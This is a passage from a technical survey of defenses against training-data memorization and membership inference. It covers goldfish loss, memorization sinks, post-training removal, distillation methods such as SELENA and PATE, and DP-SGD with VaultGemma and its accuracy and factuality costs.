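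| Training loss | TPR at 0.1% FPR, loss alone | TPR at 0.1% FPR, compression score |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, k = 3 | 3.5% | 69.5% |
| Goldfish, k = 4 | 8.5% | 88.5% |
| Goldfish, k = 8 | 54.6% | 95.8% |
| Goldfish, k = 32 | 92.2% | 99.4% |
| Goldfish, k = 128 | 96.8% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 99.8% |

At k = 3, the compression score still identified more than two-thirds of the members, though the first attack alone would have made that setting look effective. Apertus used a setting between k = 32 and k = 128, where even the weaker attack identified over 90%. The AUC was 0.49 on a model trained on none of these passages, so the attacks were detecting training and not some other difference between the two groups. However, passages repeated 50 times are easier to detect than most text.

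### Moving text away from the start of the context

Xu and colleagues also found that ordinary models reproduce a passage most readily when it came at the start of a training sequence. For another defense, they therefore replaced the first 4,000 tokens of 8,192-token sequences with random excerpts from other books, so that the text they wanted to protect always came later.

After 128 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model had a Rouge-L of 0.18 on the protected text, compared with 0.97 without the change, and its benchmark performance did not suffer. But its perplexity on that text fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.6 after 128, so it had learned a great deal about the wording. An attack that measures loss could probably still detect membership, and a better search might extract more than greedy decoding did.

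### Confining memorization to removable neurons

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) aim to let a model learn general patterns from repeated text while storing the exact wording in a part of the network that the developer can delete. In ordinary training, the model partly memorizes a passage each time it appears, then partly forgets it while training on other text. Traces of the passage build up throughout the network.

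In the main small-scale design, 70% of the neurons in certain layers train on all the text, and the other 30% form a pool of "sinks". Each passage has an identifier that switches on the same 30% of the pool every time the passage appears. Other passages disturb those sinks less often than they disturb the shared neurons, so the passage's exact wording tends to accumulate in the sinks. After training, the developer removes the whole pool.

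A simpler approach is to let repeated passages update only a reserved set of neurons. Ghosal and colleagues tried this and found that it made the model worse, because the other neurons learned nothing from the repeated text. Those other neurons also came to depend on the reserved ones during training, so removing the reserved neurons made the model even worse.

The sinks worked better. In a small model trained on 100 children's stories repeated 128 times each, ordinary training brought the loss on those stories close to zero. A model trained with sinks, once they were removed, had about two-thirds the loss of a model that had not memorized the stories. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half the gap between loss on the repeated stories and loss on new ones. Performance on new stories was about as good as with ordinary repeated training, and at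 least as good as after deduplication.

Membership inference could still exploit the half of the gap that remains, and Ghosal and colleagues did not test the models against adversarial extraction. The method also needs a reliable way to recognize repeated passages. It worked when 10% of the copies had the wrong identifier, but much less well when 50% did. A developer who can find nearly all the copies could delete them instead, so sinks make most sense when repeating the text is useful.

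Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, found that example-tied dropout, an earlier version of this idea, stopped memorization completely in small language models but also kept them from learning ordinary text. Example-tied dropout gave each training example its own small set of weights, whereas Ghosal and colleagues have many passages share a pool of weights. The experiments also differ in other ways, so they don't show whether sharing explains the difference in results.

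### Removing memorized passages after training

Retraining a large model is expensive, so a developer may prefer to edit the finished one. Sakarvadia and colleagues compared 17 ways to reduce memorization: three changes to training, three forms of fine-tuning, and eleven methods that find and delete the neurons or weights responsible for memorized text.

Their best method, BalancedSubnet, learns which weights to switch off. It searches for a small set of weights that the model needs to reproduce the memorized passages, and penalizes choosing weights that the model also needs for other text. The researchers tested it on two Pythia models, using passages that the models were known to have memorized. The table shows the share of those passages that each model still reproduced exactly, along with its perplexity on other text.

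| Method | 2.8 billion: reproduced, perplexity | 6.9 billion: reproduced, perplexity | Time for the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5%, 22.0 | 89.3%, 19.5 | None |
| Slimming (deletes neurons) | 31.9%, 23.2 | 58.0%, 20.1 | 6 seconds |
| Greedy search (deletes weights) | 4.4%, 32.4 | 1.4%, 34.6 | 10 hours |
| Subnet (no penalty) | 9.9%, 30.1 | 3.2%, 29.4 | 7 minutes |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.1%, 23.0 | 6.5%, 22.7 | 4 minutes |

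BalancedSubnet removed most of the memorized passages in minutes, but it raised perplexity by 5% in the smaller model and 17% in the larger one. In tests on much smaller language models, fine-tuning on a mix of corrected and ordinary text eliminated memorization of planted noisy passages and lowered perplexity from 57 to 52. Fine-tuning took about an hour, compared with a minute and a half for BalancedSubnet.

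A removal method that works well on canaries, which are random strings planted in the training data, may do worse on real books or emails. Ghosal and colleagues found that deleting the neurons behind memorized natural stories damaged the model more than deleting those behind random strings of tokens. They argue that models memorize natural text partly with the components they use for language in general, and they proved in a simplified setting that training favors this overlap.

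Sakarvadia and colleagues counted a passage as memorized only if greedy decoding reproduced it exactly, so an edit that changed one word of the continuation would count as removing the passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out that exact-match tests therefore underestimate memorization, and proposes also counting continuations within a small distance of the original. Without such a test, low percentages like those in the table don't show that near-copies are gone.

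*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) offers some indirect evidence. In its experiments, BalancedSubnet made the model output mostly nonsense where it detected memorization, and sometimes on ordinary text. This makes the model less likely to produce near-copies of the targeted passages under normal prompting, but the nonsense is a problem for users, and an attacker could use it to infer which passages were in the training data.

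BalancedSubnet also needs a list of passages to remove, and no developer has a complete one. The same study proposes an edit that needs no list. It uses the curvature of the loss (how sharply the loss changes as the weights change) to separate weights used for memorization from those used more generally. The edit suppressed more untargeted memorized text than BalancedSubnet did, and did not produce the same nonsense. But a model that no longer reproduces a passage may still retain traces of it, and later fine-tuning can sometimes reactivate memorized text.

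## Training a second model that never sees the private records

A developer can try to keep private records away from the released model, usually by distillation, rather than remove memorized text after training. The developer trains a teacher model on the private data and has it label other examples, then trains a student model on those labels and releases only the student.

The teacher's labels are usually lists of probabilities, called soft labels. For a photograph of a dog, the soft label might be 85% dog, 12% cat and 3% everything else. This gives the student more information than the word "dog" would, so students often become quite accurate.

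The privacy argument is that the student receives only the teacher's answers, which should contain little about any one record. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* that a student trained only on a teacher's answers to non-private examples provably can't reveal more about the private records than the teacher does, but it could reveal almost as much.

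### SELENA

Distillation normally needs non-private examples, which a hospital, for instance, may not have. *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) introduces SELENA, a defense that uses the private records themselves.

1. For each record, a program randomly picks 10 of 25 teachers that will not train on it. The other 15 will, so each teacher trains on about 60% of the data.
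2. The program labels each record with the average prediction of the 10 teachers that did not train on it.
3. The student trains on all the records with these soft labels, and the developer deletes the teachers.

The student is still trained on the private records, but each record's label comes from models that were not trained on that record. The student should therefore learn to respond to members much as it would to non-members.

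Tang and colleagues also considered releasing the teachers as a group. For a record outside the training data, the group would use the 10 teachers assigned to a randomly chosen training record. They proved that an attacker who queries this group once, with the exact record, can do no better than guess. But if the attacker alters a training record slightly, it no longer matches the original, and the group may use teachers that trained on the original. Repeating a query also reveals membership, because only a training record always gets the same 10 teachers. Training a student prevents both attacks and makes predictions faster.

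The table shows their results for the student. The last column is for an ordinary model trained with early stopping, at about the same test accuracy as SELENA.

| Dataset | Test accuracy: no defense, SELENA | Best attack accuracy: no defense, SELENA | Attack accuracy with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 83.2%, 79.3% | 67.3%, 54.3% | 58.1% |
| Texas100 | 52.3%, 52.6% | 66.0%, 55.1% | 66.0% |
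| CIFAR-100 | 77.0%, 74.6% | 74.8%, 58.3% | 63.6% |

SELENA did better than early stopping on all three datasets, which adversarial regularization had failed to do on Purchase100 and Texas100. Tang and colleagues also tested SELENA against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew half the training data and used it to build a copy of the teacher group. Their evaluation was more demanding than many others, but it measured only average attack accuracy.

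### Synthetic images and training without labels

Data-free distillation replaces the student's training examples with synthetic ones. Aerni and colleagues tested a version that works as follows.

1. The developer trains a teacher on the private images.
2. A second network learns to generate images that produce typical activity inside the teacher. It does this by matching averages and variances that the teacher stored during training.
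3. The teacher labels the generated images, and the student trains on them.
4. The developer repeats steps 2 and 3 until the student stops improving.

Comparing the synthetic images with the private ones doesn't test what the teacher's labels reveal. Some researchers had argued that this method protects privacy because the two sets of images don't look alike.

Self-supervised learning trains most of the network on the images without their labels. Aerni and colleagues included it for this reason, although its developers did not design it as a privacy defense.

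1. The developer trains an encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers. It learns to give similar lists to two altered copies of the same image, such as a cropped copy and a recolored one, and different lists to different images.
2. The developer freezes the encoder and trains a single final layer to predict labels from its output.

Only the final layer learns from the labels, so the model has little capacity to memorize an incorrect label. The encoder still trains directly on the private images and can memorize them.

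### How PATE obtains a guarantee

PATE, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2016, also uses many teachers but provides differential privacy. Its teachers train on separate parts of the private data, so each record affects only one teacher. To label a public example, every teacher votes for a class, the program adds random noise to the vote counts, and the student learns the class with the highest noisy count.

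Suppose 70 of 100 teachers vote "bird" and 30 vote "airplane". Removing one private record can change at most one vote, which would make the count 69 to 31 or 71 to 29. The noise added to the vote counts makes these outcomes hard to tell apart, whatever the record contains.

SELENA has no such limit, because each record influences 15 teachers and it adds no noise to their predictions. In exchange, its teachers have more data to learn from, and SELENA doesn't need public examples.

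### How a wrong label reaches SELENA's student

SELENA prevents teacher models from labeling records they were trained on, but they can still label similar records. For example, if the training data contain two nearly identical photographs of a bird, one correctly labeled "bird" and the other mislabeled "airplane", a teacher trained on only the mislabeled photograph can label the other one.

The program labels the correctly labeled photograph using the 10 teachers that did not train on it. On average, six of them trained on the mislabeled one. Suppose those six give the bird in the correctly labeled photograph a 90% probability of being an airplane, and the other four give it 5%. The average is 56%, so the student learns to classify the bird as probably an airplane. If the mislabeled photograph had not been in the training data, the average would have been 5%.

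An attacker can now show the student the mislabeled photograph. If the student gives "airplane" a high probability, that suggests the photograph was in the training data. The error reached the student through the other photograph, because the mislabeled photograph's own soft label came from teachers that had never seen the wrong label.

Tang and colleagues described this weakness themselves but argued that such pairs are rare. They matched each CIFAR-100 training image with the closest test image that had a different label. Only six of the 50,000 pairs were within the smallest distance they considered, and their attack did little better than guessing except on the closest pairs.

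Aerni and colleagues instead compared CIFAR-10 images by the features that an image-recognition model detects in them. They found several near-duplicates with different labels, including two closely matching images of birds, one of which was labeled "airplane". Such pairs may well be rare, but their rarity doesn't protect the people whose records are in them.

They also attacked the teacher group directly to check where the leak came from. Querying it with the mislabeled images worked no better than guessing, but using each image's nearest neighbor in the training data revealed about as much as attacking the student.

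### Results for the most exposed images

Aerni and colleagues trained 64 CIFAR-10 models for each defense and attacked them with LiRA or an adapted version of it, first using ordinary images and then canaries chosen to suit each defense.

| Defense | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR, ordinary images | TPR at 0.1% FPR, canaries | Canaries used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% | Mislabeled images |
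| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% | Mislabeled images with duplicates |
| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% | Mislabeled images |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% | Images unlike the rest of the data |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% | Images unlike the rest of the data |

For SELENA, the attack's TPR on mislabeled images was only 13.8% without added duplicates and 52.7% with them. The second figure understates the risk to a record whose near-duplicate is definitely in the training data, because each duplicate had only a 50% chance of being included and the attack mostly failed without it. When every model trained on copies of the mislabeled images, the TPR was 99.7%. This last setup is closer to a deliberate attack on the training data than to an ordinary dataset, since the copies were also mislabeled and the researchers found no natural pairs like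 that.

Of the defenses in the table, data-free distillation had the lowest TPR on ordinary images but the highest on canaries. The student never trained on the canaries, which are mislabeled images, so information about them must have reached it through the teacher's outputs on synthetic images. Aerni and colleagues did not investigate how this happened.

Mislabeled images made poor canaries for the self-supervised models, which barely learned the wrong labels. The models predicted the wrong label for only 1.3% of the mislabeled training images, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore planted 500 shrunken ImageNet images, each from a different class, that looked unlike those in CIFAR-10.

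They also adapted LiRA to the way the encoder learns. The attack makes two altered copies of an image and measures the similarity between the encoder's outputs for them, since training makes these outputs more similar for members. Against MoCo, this raised the TPR on ordinary images from 2.0% to 23.6%, and switching to the unusual images raised it to 65.0%.

These results require access to the encoder. When the attacker could see only the final classifier's output, the adapted attack's TPR on ordinary images was 3.6% for MoCo and 7.1% for SimCLR. Publishing the encoder is therefore much riskier than offering only predictions, although unusual images were more exposed than ordinary ones even when the attacker saw only predictions.

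### Clues in unrelated examples

Jagielski and colleagues had already found that students leak information about records they never saw. They tested image, text, shopping and hospital data, with separate records for the teacher and the student. In their strongest attack, the attacker trains shadow teachers, distills each into a shadow student, and fits LiRA to the students' scores.

Distillation made the attack less successful on average, but many records remained almost as exposed as before. For 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, it lowered the attack's accuracy by less than 8 percentage points. The records most exposed in the teacher also tended to be the most exposed in the student.

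In one example, the researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether a photograph of a red parrot was in the teacher's training set, using only predictions on 10 other images. Only two of those images showed birds. Most of the others had similar red colors, and training on the parrot made the teacher slightly more likely to classify them as birds.

A plausible explanation for the leak in data-free distillation is that a synthetic image can contain a feature, such as a color, that the teacher has come to associate with a private record's label, even if the image doesn't resemble the record as a whole. One record may have little effect on one answer, but the student combines many answers. Jagielski and colleagues found that attacking the student worked better than analyzing the teacher's answers directly, even though the student learned only from those answers.

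Similarity between the teacher's and student's data still made the leak worse. When the researchers restored near-duplicates they had removed from CIFAR-10, teacher records with a duplicate in the student's data became easier to identify. This is a reason to remove duplicates between the two datasets as well as within each one.

Distillation protects private records even less when they are in the student's own training data. In that setting, an attacker who did not know the teacher model and had to train a substitute for it could still reach a true-positive rate of about 1% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ten times the rate from guessing.

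### Language models copy less text after distillation

For extraction, the evidence on distillation is more favorable. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned large teachers on a million web passages, then trained smaller models on the same passages, either to predict the next token as usual or to match the teacher's probabilities for it. The table gives the share of passages that each model completed exactly from a 50-token prefix, and the smaller models' perplexity on new text.

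| Model family | Teacher | Ordinary fine-tuning | Distilled student | Perplexity: ordinary, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% | 17.69, 17.31 |
| OLMo-2 | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% | 34.61, 28.15 |
| Qwen-3 | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% | 33.23, 25.65 |

The students memorized less than half as much as the ordinary models and predicted new text better. In the Pythia family, the teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the ordinary model had not, and the student reproduced 18 of them.

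Borkar and colleagues suggest that the training objective explains the difference. Ordinary training pushes the model to put all its probability on the exact next token, even in a passage too difficult for it to predict. Distillation lets the student spread probability over several plausible tokens. The passages that students memorized were mostly simple, repetitive ones that the teacher and the ordinary model had memorized too.

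These students trained on the same passages as their teachers, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when a student never sees the private text. It also measures only exact copying. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that none of the distillation methods it tested protected the teacher's private data from membership inference, with AUCs above 0.70 for some students based on GPT-2. Smaller students leaked slightly less but were much less useful. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) found that attacks had similar overall accuracy on teachers and students, but students protected members less well.

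The two kinds of leakage can even respond differently to the same setting. Many distillation methods divide the teacher's raw scores z by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

For two options scoring 4 and 2, raising the temperature T from 1 to 2 changes their probabilities from 88% and 12% to 73% and 27%. Borkar and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduced exact copying. But in Jagielski and colleagues' image classifiers, lowering the temperature from 4 to 0.1 cut the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% to about a quarter, with little change in accuracy. Higher temperatures raise the probabilities the student sees for less likely classes, and these probabilities also carry information about membership.

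### Hiding the reference answers from the student

Some newer methods let only the teacher see the sensitive part of a record. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer to a question. The teacher, which also has a reference answer, supplies probabilities for each token of the student's attempt. A clinic could use this to train a student on case descriptions while showing the doctors' confidential notes only to the teacher.

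*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker who already has a question and its reference answer can tell that they were in the training data. Measuring the probability the student assigns to the reference answer hardly works, because the student was never trained to produce that answer, so the paper's attack examines the text the student generates.

1. The attacker trains eight reference models in the same way on similar data that exclude the record.
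2. The attacker gives the target model the question and reference answer, and has it write eight responses.
3. For each token, the attacker subtracts the highest log-probability among the reference models from the target's log-probability. All the models see only the question and the response so far.
4. The attacker averages these differences, giving negative ones much less weight. A high average suggests membership.

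In one test on mathematics problems, only 7% of tokens had a positive difference, so an ordinary average would have hidden most of the evidence. Across 15 students trained on mathematics, medical questions or programming, the attack's average AUC was 0.875. It identified 21% to 74% of members at an FPR of 1%. A version that used only the target's text output, without its probabilities, had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.85.

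Some of the leak may come from the questions rather than the hidden answers, because the students had trained on the members' questions but not the non-members'. For one student, leaving the reference answer out of step 2 lowered the AUC only from 0.916 to 0.880. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can identify the records, but not how much the student reveals about the notes that only the teacher saw.

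Lu and colleagues also tried DP-SGD, with ε of about 8. This reduced the attack's success to roughly chance, but distillation's gain over the original model fell from 5.0 to 1.7 percentage points in mathematics and from 4.0 to almost zero on medical questions.

### Releasing synthetic text

A developer can also have a teacher write synthetic text and use or publish it in place of the private data, but the teacher may reproduce text it has memorized. To test this, Borkar and colleagues gave the Pythia teacher the first 50 tokens of each training passage, then trained a student on those tokens plus the teacher's continuation. Wherever the teacher had memorized the continuation, the synthetic text contained the private passage word for word.

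This student memorized about as much overall as the one that matched the teacher's probabilities. But it reproduced 50 passages that the teacher had memorized and the ordinary model had not, while the other student reproduced 18. Using real prefixes probably made copying more likely than having the teacher write from general instructions would have.

*The Canary's Echo* (2025) considers an attacker who sees only the synthetic text. The attacker can train a new model on it and measure the probability that model assigns to a private record, or search for the synthetic passages most similar to the record. The study found that the usual canaries, which are strange and unpredictable, work poorly here because they have little influence on what the teacher writes. A teacher may memorize a random string but never include it in a synthetic customer review. An auditor who planted only such strings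 could wrongly conclude that the synthetic text was safe, even if it revealed ordinary records.

### Accuracy and computing costs

In Aerni and colleagues' tests, SELENA lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and data-free distillation lowered it by 2.1 points. The self-supervised models were about 6 points less accurate than the undefended model, although they also used a different network design. Tang and colleagues cite accuracy losses of 0.7 to 6.7 points for PATE.

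SELENA's main drawback is the computation needed to train 25 teachers. On CIFAR-100, Tang and colleagues needed 29.6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.8 hours for an undefended model. They estimate that it would take 3 hours with enough processors to train all the teachers at once. Predictions take no more computation than usual because the developer keeps only the student.

Data-free distillation ran for 240 rounds. Each round added 256 synthetic images and trained the student for five passes over all the images so far. Counting repeats, the student processed about 37 million images, compared with about 10 million for the undefended model. The developer also had to train the teacher and the image generator. The self-supervised encoders trained for 800 passes over the data, plus 100 for the final layer, compared with 200 for the undefended model.

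## Adding noise during training

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains a model directly on private records but puts a fixed limit on how much any one record can influence it. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu et al., 2016) introduced the method. Distillation puts no such limit on the teacher model, so the student model can still reveal a private record.

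### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD changes how training computes the gradient. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which changing the weights would reduce the loss fastest. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each batch of records.

1. The program picks a random batch, and each record has the same small probability q of being in it.
2. It computes a separate gradient g_i for each record in the batch.
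3. If a gradient's length ‖g_i‖ is greater than a limit C, the program shrinks it to length C without changing its direction. This is clipping.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum. The constant σ is the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the result by the batch size B and uses it to update the weights.

As a formula, the noisy gradient is

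g̃ = (1/B) · [ Σ g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + σC · z ]

where z is a list of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution.

Suppose a model has only two weights and C is 1. A record with the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, contributes (0.6, 0.8) after clipping. A record with the gradient (0.3, 0.4) is unchanged because its gradient has length 0.5. Without clipping, a very unusual record could have a gradient of any length, so no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it.

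The noise does less damage in large batches. With σ = 1 and C = 1, it has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight after averaging over 100 records, but only 0.0001 after averaging over 10,000. The useful part of the gradient, which many records share, doesn't shrink like this. But larger batches take more computation and use each record more often, which weakens the privacy guarantee unless the dataset grows too.

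### How epsilon grows over a training run

Every step that uses a record can reveal a little more about it, so the total ε grows as training continues. This growth is slowed because an attacker doesn't know which steps used the record, and because the random errors from different steps partly cancel out. *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) gives an approximate rule for the total. If one step has a privacy loss of ε for the records in its batch, random sampling reduces this to about qε for the whole dataset, and the total after T steps is about qε√T.

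In the original DP-SGD experiments, ε grew roughly with the square root of the number of training steps. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε was 1.26 after 10,000 steps and 2.55 after 40,000, so four times as many steps about doubled it. An older method of calculating ε gave 9.34 and 24.22 for the same training. With better accounting, a developer can prove a stronger guarantee for the same model, or add less noise for the same guarantee.

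Developers usually set δ to at most about one divided by the number of records, then calculate the noise needed for the ε they want.

### What the guarantee rules out

The limit on membership inference given earlier, TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, also appears in *That which we call private* (2019). Applying the definition of differential privacy to the attacker's other kind of error, missed members, gives a second limit, which *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) combines with the first:

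TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR)

Whichever limit is lower applies. With a negligible δ, they give the following maximums at an FPR of 0.1%.

| ε | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

An ε of 2 rules out most confident claims that an example was in the training data. At ε = 8, the evidence that a model resists attacks is largely empirical, because the guarantee permits far more leakage than Aerni and colleagues found even in undefended CIFAR-10 models.

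Even at ε = 2, differential privacy only weakly limits an attacker's average accuracy. An attacker who faces equal numbers of members and non-members can be right up to 1/(1 + e^(−ε)) of the time, or 88%. Real attacks usually do much worse. Differential privacy has to hold even against an attacker who knows every other training record, and few know that much. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) studies a weaker definition, in which the attacker doesn't know which half of a pool of records the developer used. It describes a procedure that holds such an attacker to two-thirds accuracy but does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε, so a defense can limit realistic attackers without guaranteeing protection against better-informed ones.

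A single pair of ε and δ can also understate what the noise guarantees. The same training run satisfies many such pairs, which together form a curve of the highest TPR at each FPR. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, give the curve for Gaussian noise, which is equivalent to

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a larger μ means weaker privacy. A procedure that follows this curve with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has a μ of about 1.67, which limits the TPR to about 8% at an FPR of 0.1%. DP-SGD's curve differs somewhat because its batches are random, but a developer who calculates it may be able to prove a much stronger privacy guarantee than ε = 8 implies.

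Similar limits apply to extraction, but the attacker's chance of guessing the secret without the model replaces the FPR. With ε = 8 and a negligible δ, the chance of naming a random nine-digit number in one guess rises from one in a billion to at most one in 335,000. But if an attacker could already guess someone's diagnosis with 25% probability, even ε = 2 allows that to rise to as much as 90%. Differential privacy can therefore protect long random secrets at values of ε that guarantee little against membership inference.

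### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model described in the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025). At the time, it was the largest openly released language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Google trained the model for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times the size of its dataset. The developers chose short sequences to leave more computation for large batches.

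VaultGemma's developers ran the prefix-and-suffix test for extraction on about a million samples of the training data, counting both exact copies and continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. They detected neither in VaultGemma's output, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorized some text. They reported no membership inference tests.

The model is much less capable than an ordinary one of the same size. The table gives its scores on grade-school science (ARC-E), choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), social situations (SIQA) and trivia (TriviaQA).

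| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | SIQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 46.2 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.3 | 61.0 | 49.3 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.1 | 47.9 | Not reported | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. These scores broadly support that, although VaultGemma did clearly worse than GPT-2 on HellaSwag. VaultGemma trailed Gemma 3 by only 3 points on social situations but by more than 28 on trivia, which depends most on remembering individual facts.

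### When one person has many records

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time. Google's developers gave some sources more weight by sampling their documents repeatedly, up to seven times. The guarantee treats each resulting sequence as a separate record, even if two are identical, so it is weaker for text that appears in several sequences.

Applying the single-copy limit once per copy, using each result as the next FPR, gives the limit for several copies of a sequence. At ε = 2 and an FPR of 0.1%, the highest possible TPR is 0.74% for one copy, 5.5% for two, 40% for three, 92% for four and above 99.9% for seven. Most sources contributed fewer than three copies of a document, but the same text may also have appeared on several websites.

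The training program also cut long documents into several sequences. If a 20-page medical file were in the data, the guarantee would cover each piece but not the whole file. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that its output should reveal essentially nothing about a fact that appears in only one sequence, but that it can generally reproduce a fact that appears in many. They recommend protecting all of a person's data as one unit where the developer knows whose data it is. This is much harder with web pages, since one page can mention many people, each of whom may appear on many other pages.

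### Smaller models and much more data

Before building VaultGemma, Google researchers studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation in private training. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT models, which predict missing words, at sizes up to 778 million parameters and at 18 noise levels. They assumed that a model's final loss depends mainly on its size, the number of training steps and the noise-batch ratio, which is σ/B when C is 1. This let them estimate the loss for many combinations of batch size, dataset size and ε without training a model for each.

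The best private models were much smaller than the best non-private ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter, but private training with ε between 1 and 10 usually worked best with 1,000 to 100,000. VaultGemma used about 53,000. The best settings needed 5 to 100 times less computation than the less suitable ones tested.

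With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, more computation helped little beyond about 10²⁰ operations, at which point the best model had 114 million parameters. Further improvement required more people's data or a weaker privacy guarantee. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model efficiently could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. VaultGemma could have a smaller ε partly because its training data contained roughly 13 billion sequences and its privacy guarantee applied to each one separately.

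The experiments didn't cover models larger than VaultGemma, so the results for very large models are extrapolations. But a revised version of the method predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%, which is good evidence that it works at that size.

### Private models state more falsehoods

Benchmark scores and perplexity don't measure how often a model makes things up. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues tested for fabrication in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026) by having models write encyclopedia articles.

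The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training data end in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on artificial intelligence and 231 on science that did not exist before the cutoff. They then gave the model each title and had it write the article. Another language model split the result into individual claims and checked each against the real article. The FactScore is the percentage of claims that the real article supports.

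They also compared VaultGemma with models trained without differential privacy.

| Model | FactScore, AI articles | FactScore, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 49.4 | 50.3 |
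| VaultGemma, pretrained at ε = 2 | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 27.7 | 39.1 |

GPT-J learned nothing measurable about the AI topics when fine-tuned at ε = 8, and most of those topics were entirely new to it. The drop in performance was larger in pretraining. VaultGemma scored 11 points below Gemma 3 on the science articles and about the same as GPT-2 XL, which was released before any of those articles existed.

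Five computer science students who rated claims from 30 of the AI topics also found the model trained with DP less accurate. On topics where both models' articles had FactScores of at least 50%, the source supported 54% of the claims by the model trained without DP and 32% of the claims by the model trained with ε = 16.

Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of the noise. The private GPT-J models were trained in batches of 4,096 and the ordinary one in batches of 8, so the ordinary model received several hundred times as many updates. Large batches are normal in private training, but the batch size may explain some of the difference. VaultGemma has no exact non-private counterpart, since Gemma 2 is twice its size and Gemma 3 was trained on different data.

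On many science topics, the model with ε = 16 had lower perplexity than the one fine-tuned without DP, yet its average FactScore was worse. Many studies of private training, including the tests on court cases described earlier, measure usefulness by perplexity, so they may miss this loss of factuality.

Ramesh and colleagues found that DP-SGD spread the models' predictions over more tokens, which makes wrong answers more likely. In a toy model that learned which word follows which, they found that adding noise to the word counts also made false statements more common. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage the knowledge GPT-J had gained in pretraining.

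### Rare facts and small groups

A rough calculation for VaultGemma shows why rare facts are the hardest to learn. Each sequence was in about four batches on average, so its gradients, each clipped to norm C, could add up to at most about 4C in any one direction. Over 100,000 steps, the noise in that direction typically adds up to 0.614C × √100,000, or about 194C. One sequence's contribution is much smaller than this noise, but a fact that appears in 1,000 sequences could contribute up to 4,000C, which is well above it. The calculation ignores how training rescales each step, but the same comparison applies to any pattern that only a few records share.

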